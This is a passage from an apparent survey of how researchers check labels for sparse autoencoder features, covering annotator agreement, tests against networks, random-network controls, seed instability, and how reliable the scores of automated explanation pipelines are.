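Paulo and Belrose avoided labels by asking readers to find the intruder, the one excerpt in five that does not activate the feature. They adapted this from a 2009 test of topic models, in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a list. Each excerpt is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted. The intruder comes from text that activates other features, and they highlighted a similar number of random tokens in it so that readers could not identify it by the highlighting alone.

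The human readers averaged 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%, but they scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Two people also did the test on the same 40 features, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87.

That is the best evidence so far that two people find the same text features easy or hard to recognise, but it comes from a very small test. Each person saw only three to five puzzles per feature, so a single lucky guess could raise a score by 20 to 33 percentage points. A correlation is also unaffected by constant differences, so it would have been 1 even if one person had scored exactly 20 points lower than the other on every feature.

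The readers may also have picked the right intruder for different reasons. Suppose the excerpts are four apologetic emails from shops and one recipe. One reader rejects the recipe because the other excerpts are apologies, a second because they contain bad news, and a third because they are about customer service. All three are right, but they would label the feature differently. Paulo and Belrose accept this, since they count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The intruder task works well for testing whether a feature's examples belong together, but an annotator still has to decide what to call them.

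### Judging finished interpretations

In two studies from 2026, several people judged the same material, with very different results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, which words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" would have the role of steering the model from cats towards affectionate language.

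Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of 40 of these interpretations on a five-point scale. Neither could see the other's ratings or the system's own scores. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40, with a kappa of 0.826.

That kappa is far higher than the 0.31 in the worked example, although raw agreement rose only from 85% to 92.5%. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features whose interpretations had low, middling and high scores, which made passes and failures more balanced. Based on the published figures, chance agreement was about 57%, compared with 78% in the worked example. In a random sample where almost every interpretation passed, the same two people could disagree just as rarely and get a much lower kappa.

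The annotators agreed less when they had to choose a category. For each feature, they decided whether the input and output had the same meaning, different but connected meanings, or no clear connection. They chose the same category for 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576.

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found almost no agreement beyond chance among nine people, from beginners to experts, who rated a chat system's answers about the components of two image networks. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.021 for one network and −0.009 for the other. The usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

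Chouman and colleagues think the scores are low because experts were consistently stricter, rather than because people disagreed at random. Experts rated the answers about the first network 3.76 on average, compared with 4.17 for beginners, and the gap was wider for the second network. The researchers also point out that two ratings of the same item were within one point of each other 78% of the time for the first network and 76% for the second.

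The experts' greater strictness only partly explains the result. Average scores were close to 4, which leaves little room for large differences. The raters gave identical scores 32% of the time, while two people picking 3, 4 or 5 at random would do so 33% of the time and would be within one point of each other 78% of the time. If the raters had differed only in strictness, they should have ranked the seven qualities in much the same order. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.260 for one network and 0.083 for the other.

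These raters weren't reading SAE features, so their disagreement is weak evidence about feature labels. It does suggest that broad questions such as "is this trustworthy?" are a poor basis for comparing annotators. The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues had similar expertise and answered a narrower question, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in agreement to the question alone.

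### Would two people write the same label?

High agreement about a finished label does not show that two annotators would have written that label themselves, because several labels can fit the same examples well enough to be approved. Someone who sees the label "apologies" and then reads 20 apologies will probably approve it, and so will a second reader. If neither had seen the label, one might have written "customer service" and the other "bad news".

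*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) is the largest test of whether people agree when they write descriptions from scratch. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven image networks, three online workers each described what 15 images had in common. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.27.

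For one neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". They seem to have seen the same pattern, but their labels apply to different images. A comb fits only the second label, while bicycle spokes fit the third but not the first. Other differences were trivial. For another neuron, all three mentioned animal legs, but one specified the upper part and another added birds.

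BERTScore doesn't distinguish trivial differences in wording from important ones, so the low averages probably exaggerate the disagreement. The workers also earned only eight cents per description and spent about 30 seconds on each. Careful annotators might do better, and SAE features may be easier to describe than neurons.

Annotators may agree more about which items belong together than about what to call them. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to sort highlighted regions of bird photographs into groups and name them. For each pair of people, the researchers then matched one person's groups with the other's. For red-winged blackbirds, the matched groups covered an average of 96% of the regions that both people had named, but for mallards only 69%.

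The names matched less reliably. Often one name was just broader than the other. For example, one person's "open wing" might be another's "wing". Some people named a region after its brightest spot, while others described everything highlighted. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that readers should not assume a word means exactly the same thing to different annotators.

The choice of examples also affects how similar the labels are. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models describe computer-generated images meant to show what activates each of 100 SAE features. The researchers converted the descriptions to embeddings and measured how widely they were spread. The descriptions were more alike with one method of generating images than with two others. Annotators who see only the strongest examples may likewise agree more than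 those who see the whole range, but only because they have seen less.

None of these studies reports how often two people independently write equivalent labels for the same text feature. In *C²R* (2026), three people went through the labelling and scoring process for 30 text features, but the researchers compared them with a scorer model instead of with one another.

Such a study would need a better measure of agreement than similar wording. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) rejects the idea that each neuron has one correct description, because some neurons have several meanings and others respond to patterns that have no name. Two annotators could therefore write different labels without either being wrong. A fairer test would give each label to a different new reader and have all the readers sort the same new passages. "Bad news" and "disappointing replies" share no words but would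 probably produce much the same sorting. "Apologies" would not, because a reader using that label would leave out the rejection letters.

### Should annotators have to agree?

Researchers who build shared codebooks often treat agreement as a minimum requirement. If two people with the same instructions code a passage differently, the instructions are unclear or the passage is ambiguous, and either will cause trouble for later users. An agreement score also helps researchers find these problems. In *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023), annotators marked the quantities in texts and what each one measured. After each of five rounds, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, discussed their disagreements and amended the guidelines where necessary.

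Agreement fell in the third round, and the annotators found that they disagreed about how many words to include when marking the property that someone had measured. After they settled this, alpha rose above 0.67 in the fourth round and stayed there in the fifth. MAST, a list of the ways teams of AI agents fail, was also developed in rounds like these.

Annotators who discuss every disagreement over repeated rounds also learn each other's habits, so they may end up agreeing for reasons that aren't in the guidelines. A newcomer who has only the written instructions provides a better test of the guidelines.

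Braun and Clarke reject agreement scores for reflexive thematic analysis because researchers produce the themes, so there is no correct coding for two people to converge on. If two coders agree, that may only show that they were trained to code the same way.

In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2019), McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte found agreement scores in only about one in nine qualitative papers on how people use computers. They think scores are often unsuitable when codes are a step in the researcher's thinking rather than the product of the research, as in much grounded theory. They see a stronger case for scores when several people have to apply the same codes consistently.

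Crabtree (2025), in *H is for human and how (not) to evaluate qualitative research*, objects to reviewers demanding agreement scores. He wrote the article after a journal rejected his study of how practitioners deal with AI risk, for which he and his colleagues had interviewed five people. He argues that natural scientists look for causes in nature, whereas qualitative researchers interpret a human world that its members already understand. In his view, their findings come from their relationships with particular participants, so nobody should expect another researcher to reproduce them. He wants reviewers to ask other questions, including whether the researchers explain how they reached their interpretation and whether the data make it self-evident.

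By Crabtree's own distinction, feature labels belong mostly with the natural sciences, because a network responds the same way whoever the annotator is. His test of self-evidence also relies on a culture that researchers, readers and participants share, and a network isn't part of that culture. The label "apologies", for example, looked self-evident until AK read the rejection letters.

The objections are stronger for the early stages of annotation. If AK and a colleague had needed to agree on every code from the first passage onward, they would probably have chosen the safest ones, such as "contains the word sorry". AK's hunch about bad news would have counted as a disagreement. Two people are more likely to come up with rival ideas worth testing if they read separately and compare notes only after each has a label.

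Agreement is a reasonable minimum for labels that other people will use. A researcher who searches a dictionary for "deception" sees only a short phrase, not the annotator's reasoning. If two careful readers would apply that phrase to different passages, the search results will mislead at least one of them. The requirement should cover the finished label and the rules for applying it, but not the memos or early codes.

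Only some labels need a second reader. Crabtree notes that natural scientists seldom replicate a result unless they have a particular reason, such as doubt about an important finding. Annotators could similarly have a second person label a random sample of features, to estimate how reliable the labels are, plus every feature that supports a safety monitor or a published claim. If the two readers still disagree after discussing a feature, they should record both labels in the log, because the feature may have two senses and each reader may have found one.

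## Testing whether a label is true of the network

A label that careful annotators agree on can still be wrong, either because they all misread the passages or because the network does not use the pattern they found. To catch these errors, researchers have to derive predictions from the label and test them on the network.

### Predicting activation on unseen text

The simplest test is to have someone who knows only the label read new passages and guess which ones activate the feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a language model does the guessing, and the score is the share of passages it gets right.

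A label can get a high score even if it is far too broad. Suppose a test uses 100 active and 100 inactive passages, and the label fits 95 of the active ones and one of the inactive ones, for a score of 97%. If only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature in ordinary text, then out of 100,000 passages the label will fit 95 active ones and 999 inactive ones. The feature is therefore active on only 9% of the text that its label describes, and a safety monitor that relied on the feature to detect such text would miss the other 91%.

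*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found errors of this kind in an early set of automated labels, which another team had made by using GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random from the 1,700 or so with the best scores. For each label, they had a language model write sentences that fit it and collected sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fit its label, and the label fit 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

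The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds to "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only if a random passage mentions 2001. Near-misses, such as passages that mention 2001, are therefore as important for testing a label as for writing one.

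Vague wording also makes labels hard to disprove. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If lasagne doesn't activate a neuron with that label, the annotator can decide afterwards that lasagne isn't related to pizza. A codebook can prevent this by stating in advance what counts as related.

### Writing new text

Researchers can write a test passage instead of waiting for a useful one to turn up. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated this for a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new passages that activate it.

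One study tested 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on prediction. Of these features, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages meant to imitate their real examples, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. To check whether the imitations were poor, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

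These figures describe only part of the dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled. The excluded features were either too rare or stopped being active when the researchers shortened the passages. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one. For example, a "maths" feature may be inactive on algebra because the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature.

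The researchers gave the writing model no labels because they wanted to test the features themselves. An annotator can learn more by testing both passages written from the examples and passages written from the label. If the first kind activates the feature but the second does not, the label is probably inaccurate. If neither does, the feature may have gaps that no short label could describe, or everyone may have overlooked the property that activates it.

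### Changing the feature

Both of these tests show when a feature is active, but not what it does. To find that out, researchers change its activity and watch the output.

Huang and colleagues ran a model on one sentence while giving some of its neurons the values they had on another sentence. If certain neurons represent years, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer 2001. On most tasks, changing neurons with relevant labels had about as much effect as changing random neurons. They got much stronger effects when they ignored the labels and chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them.

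SAE features do better than that, though not reliably. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied features with automated labels in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Some features had the effect on the model's output that their labels suggested. When they amplified a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

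One feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use words like "casket". The feature's inputs and its effect on the output were consistent, since both involved the letters "coff", and only the label was wrong. Testing the label on a single near-miss, such as a word that is spelled like "coffee" but unrelated in meaning, would have exposed the mistake.

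Other cases are harder to explain. A feature labelled as being about pigeons was active on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers amplified it and asked for an example of a bird, the model changed its answer from a hummingbird to an American robin. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only when they doubled the strength. Trying different strengths until one gives the expected answer makes the test much easier to pass, so it is better to choose the strength in advance.

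Labels that look accurate may not distinguish between features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to match each label. The intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five sets.

The researchers chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how often it does. Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when someone changes it, much as regulators can approve a drug without knowing everything it does in the body. That makes sense for controlling a model, but a monitor only reads a feature's activity, so its users still need to know what activates the feature.

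### What would refute each label for the "bad news" feature?

The annotator AK has already rejected "courteous set phrases" because thank-you notes did not activate the feature, and a curt flight notice has cast doubt on the word "polite". It is harder to explain away results like these if AK writes down beforehand what would count against each label:

| Label | On unseen text | On newly written text | After an intervention |
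|---|---|---|---|
| "Apologies" | Many active passages contain no apology. | "Sorry for the wait, your free upgrade is ready" and similar messages do not activate it. | Amplifying it does not make "sorry" more likely. |
| "Courteous set phrases" | Many active passages are curt. | Thank-you notes do not activate it. | Amplifying it does not make "thank you" or "kind" more likely. |
| "Polite delivery of bad news" | Many active passages are blunt or contain good news. | Blunt notices activate it as strongly as tactful ones. | Amplifying it makes refusals more likely but no more tactful. |
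| "Bad news" | Many active passages contain only good or neutral news. | Bad news on a new subject, such as a failed exam, does not activate it. | Suppressing it partway through a rejection letter leaves a refusal just as likely. |

One odd passage is not enough to reject a label, so AK also has to decide how many count as "many". The flight notice is a single case, so AK should write other blunt notices before dropping the label "polite".

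The last column tests the further claim that the model uses the feature. The feature might track bad news reliably without the model using it. The label "bad news" would then still correctly describe what activates the feature, but it would mislead anyone hoping to use the feature to control refusals.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

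*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned in training, yet many interpretability methods still produce plausible explanations of the randomized network. This happens partly by chance, because a network has so many parts to test, and partly because the input has structure, some of which survives a pass through random layers.

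In one experiment in the paper, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations in each layer of BERT, then did the same with 100 randomised copies of BERT. The classifiers for the real network beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the classifiers for the random copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the classifiers for the real network did significantly better than those for the random copies only in the middle layers.

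A third problem, which also affects trained networks, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations equally well. AK's first 20 passages, for example, fit both "apologies" and "bad news". Choosing between them requires a different kind of observation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would say what question the explanation answers, report how uncertain it is, and test it against alternatives such as randomised networks. If several explanations fit, they would report all of them. For the comparison with random networks, the paper gives the formula

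p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + random networks tested)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

To apply this to reading, someone could train SAEs on randomised copies of a network, mix their feature pages with the real ones, and have annotators label and test them all without knowing which are which. If labels for the random networks' pages pass just as often, passing is weak evidence for a label. Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests that training made a difference, but not that the label describes what the network learned.

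Researchers can also keep the network and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed either the directions of the features or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A good label score and a successful intervention together therefore do not establish that an SAE has found the network's own units. Some measures do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores for how well features match concepts in images fell sharply for an untrained SAE.

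### When is striking structure enough?

Olah and Jermyn would accept a finding without a statistical test if it shows the signal of structure, no matter how many uninteresting specimens the researcher looked at first. But the dead salmon study seems to show that the number of places searched matters a great deal.

How remarkable a pattern is depends on how easily it could arise by luck. If a pattern has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given feature, finding it is remarkable even after a search through a million features. A pattern with a one-in-twenty chance would appear by luck in about 50,000 of them. Nobody can calculate this chance for a page of text excerpts, but a randomised network gives a rough estimate.

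Besides luck, the input may explain the structure. It could account for a striking feature page, but not for the connections between curve detectors, which are part of the trained network. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the researchers predicted the location of places from a language model's activations when it read their names. The predictions explained about 45% of the variation even before the first layer's computation. So even if the predictions formed a recognisable map of the world, much of it would come from the representations of the words rather than from computation in the layers.

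Striking structure is enough to show that a pattern exists when neither luck nor the input could plausibly have produced it. It is also enough to make a label worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work that only generates hypotheses from its proposal, so an annotator can follow up a striking page without a control. A control is needed when someone wants to publish the label as a finding or build a monitor on it.

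### Different dictionaries, different features

All of these tests start from a feature found by one SAE, and another SAE for the same network might not contain that feature.

A larger dictionary can contain features that a smaller one lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the small version of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

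Other features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions or combinations of features in the smaller ones. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square", while a larger one has a single feature for "blue square". Training encourages this because it favors using fewer features at a time. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the features, it split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts including scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. They doubt that any dictionary size yields a complete list of basic units, and advise researchers to pick whichever size suits the task.

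Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which determines the random numbers training starts from. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE (identical directions score 1). For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

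Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The features that almost never reappeared were often about word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions.

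The unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space with each seed, even though their individual directions changed.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, and their labels often scored as well or better on prediction. A high label score is therefore no evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

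Suppose AK labels every feature in one of the Llama 3 dictionaries and publishes the result as a codebook. If a colleague trains another dictionary with a new seed, about 70% of AK's entries will have no counterpart in it. The entries may still be true, since AK's features respond to the same passages whether or not another dictionary contains them. But AK cannot present the codebook as a list of the model's concepts, or conclude from a dozen deception features that the model distinguishes a dozen kinds of deception. Sociologists expect two analysts to divide the same interviews differently, but a new seed can change how features are divided even when the same person does all the reading.

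AK could record how many other dictionaries contain each feature, and base claims about the model on the features that recur. When features are unstable, a label for a group of them may be more durable than a label for each feature, because the region the group covers is more reproducible than any single direction.

### Present, used, and for what?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. It draws on neuroscience, where researchers first looked for single cells that represent a face, then found that much of the information lies in the joint activity of many cells. An annotator who finds a "bad news" feature should therefore check whether the information is also available from other features alone.

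Hu and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse when a label is short. The first is that information is present, meaning that someone could tell from the feature's activity whether a letter contains bad news. The second is that the model uses this information, in which case suppressing the feature should change what the model writes. The third concerns the feature's role, or what the model uses it for.

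Changing the output by intervening on a feature may not show what role the feature plays. The "bad news" feature might help the model decide on a rejection, or it might only set the tone once the decision is made. To distinguish these, AK could suppress the feature just before the verdict in a letter to a job applicant. If the feature affects the decision, the model should become more likely to offer the job. If it affects only the tone, the model should still reject the applicant but be less likely to write "unfortunately".

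Interventions also disturb the rest of the system. When neuroscientists briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, its song worsens at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Suddenly silencing the region seems to disrupt other regions that can eventually function without it. In language models, when researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. A feature may therefore matter even if suppressing it has little effect.

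Hu and colleagues support their advice with examples from earlier research, but they have not tested whether following it reduces mistakes. Still, their distinctions help show where careful reading can contribute. Constant comparison and clear codebook rules can make a label fit the passages that activate a feature more closely. Researchers can also use qualitative methods to find rival labels, which matters because they can only use an experiment to compare explanations that somebody has thought of.

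Experiments are needed to establish whether the model uses the information, what role the feature plays, whether a random network would produce an equally convincing page, and whether another seed would produce the same feature. Reading cannot answer any of these questions. AK could read every passage that activates the "bad news" feature and still not know whether the model would write fewer rejections without it.

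## How automated explanation pipelines work and what their scores measure

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In an automated explanation pipeline, one model (the explainer) reads examples and proposes a label, and another (the scorer) uses the label to predict where the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the score. Researchers use these scores to decide which labels to trust, and average them over many features to compare types of SAE.

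### From examples to a score

For example, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, run the pipeline in three steps:

1. Software runs the model on 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens each and keeps the ten on which the feature is most active.
2. The explainer reads these ten, with the active tokens highlighted, and describes what they have in common in one or two sentences. Its instructions ask it to be specific and to admit when the pattern is unclear.
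3. The scorer sees the label and a set of excerpts, but not the activations. It predicts which excerpts or tokens activate the feature, and software checks the predictions.

The second step is very short by the standards of grounded theory. The explainer receives only strong activations, writes no codes, and cannot revise a label that fails on some of the test excerpts.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues later found many errors in those labels. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues published a cheaper version that could handle millions of SAE features, mainly by giving the scorer an easier task.

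### Four kinds of score

**Simulation** is the original method. The scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. If a is the real strength on a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Suppose the real strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. The correlation is 0.95, and doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real values.

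**Detection** needs just one answer per excerpt: does it activate the feature or not? The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive excerpts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active excerpts judged active + share of inactive excerpts judged inactive)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues report the area under a curve instead, but for yes-or-no answers the two numbers are the same.

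**Fuzzing** also uses yes-or-no answers, but about particular tokens. Software marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. The marked tokens are ones that activate the feature in active excerpts and arbitrary ones in inactive excerpts.

**Purity** tests the feature as much as the label. The scorer rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the concept in the label (0, 1 or 2), and software discards the 1s as ambiguous. It then ranks the remaining excerpts from strongest to weakest activation. For each excerpt that expresses the concept, it calculates what share of the excerpts up to and including that one express it, and the score is the average of those shares. If the first and third of three excerpts express the concept, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83.

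A detection score depends heavily on the excerpts in the test. Suppose a pipeline scores two labels for AK's feature, "apologies" and "bad news", on ten active and ten inactive excerpts. With invented results for three versions of the test, the scores might be:

| Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | "Apologies" | "Bad news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | Ten random | ½ × (10/10 + 10/10) = 1.00 | ½ × (10/10 + 10/10) = 1.00 |
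| Ten from the whole range | Ten random | ½ × (4/10 + 10/10) = 0.70 | ½ × (9/10 + 10/10) = 0.95 |
| Ten from the whole range | Ten near-misses, half of them cheerful apologies | ½ × (4/10 + 5/10) = 0.45 | ½ × (9/10 + 9/10) = 0.90 |

The label "apologies" scores perfectly on the easiest test and worse than guessing on the hardest. Van der Ben and colleagues use the easiest kind of detection test, with the ten strongest excerpts and ten random inactive ones.

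### Outputs, agents and human concepts

The basic pipeline labels a feature based only on what activates it, not on how the feature affects the model's output. Output-based methods amplify the feature and describe the tokens that become more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that combining both kinds of description makes a label more faithful, according to Liu and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues keep the two descriptions separate so that they can check how often the descriptions match. They examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which both descriptions had passed their tests. For 71% of these features, the two descriptions differed in meaning. One feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on the word "progress" and, for no apparent reason, promotes British usage such as "whilst". Someone who amplified that feature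 because of the label "progress" would get more British usage instead.

Their system also differs from the basic pipeline in that it is an agent that can revise its own labels. After drafting a label, it writes prompts that should activate the feature and near-misses that should not, runs the model on them, and uses the failures to revise the label. It can repeat this up to ten times. This is close to constant comparison and theoretical sampling, although Liu and colleagues don't describe it in those terms. Their score combines the share of prompts that activate the feature with the share of near-misses that don't. The agent averaged 91.4% on this score, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent.

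However, the agent writes the prompts used to test its own labels. When a label fails, the agent may rewrite the prompts as well as the label, and at the end it keeps the best round. A score of 91.4% is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on prompts that someone else wrote after the agent had finished.

The agent stores successful revisions as notes for later features, much as an analyst keeps memos. After it had worked through 120 features, the share of new features that passed every test had risen from 58% to 92%, with most of the improvement coming within the first 20. The agent may have learned from the notes to write better labels, to write prompts that are easier to pass, or both.

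The agent uses about 758,000 tokens of model input and output on each feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features would need about 12 billion tokens, so the method suits a shortlist of important features better than a whole dictionary.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes a way to score features of image networks without an explainer or a scorer. The method uses bird photographs that people have already labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly. For each attribute, software looks for a feature, or a group of up to three, that is active on the photographs showing that attribute. The researchers then edit a photograph so that only this attribute changes, and check whether the matching features switch on or off.

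Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance because they have more features to choose from, so the researchers subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE. The edited images are a stricter test, and scores on them often fell in the largest dictionaries even when matching had improved. The method can't credit a feature for a concept that nobody annotated, which seriously limits its use in exploratory work.

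Researchers can also train a model specifically to put activations into words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an entire activation rather than one feature, and use reconstruction instead of a scorer.

### Would a second run give the same score?

Before comparing two SAEs by their scores, a researcher needs to know how much the scores would change if somebody ran the pipeline again. van der Ben and colleagues tested this on two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

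- the corpus (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia, or source code)
- the random draw of ten examples from a feature's hundred strongest (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the phrasing of the label (the original and three paraphrases)
- the architecture of the SAE (three designs)

They then estimated how much each of these contributed to the variation in scores. The table gives percentages for Pythia first and Apertus second:

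| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for a few of these, but the pattern is the same. Van der Ben and colleagues compare the combined total for the four pipeline choices with architecture. Combining them favours the pipeline choices, but corpus and draw each outweigh architecture on their own.

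The type of score also affects which SAE architecture looks better. On Apertus, BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka on detection (0.70 vs. 0.62) but lower on simulation (0.51 vs. 0.68).

The researchers also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, treating repeated runs like different raters. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. Again, Pythia comes first:

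| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, which suggests it is a poor test of what the label means.

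Most of the variation in scores between draws did not come from differences in the labels. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same label five times, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Rankings also varied between draws. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one feature in common with the top ten in another, which is at or near what chance would produce. When the researchers paraphrased the labels instead, the top ten lists by detection score shared about nine features. A researcher who uses scores from a single draw to pick the best-understood features may therefore be picking them almost at random.

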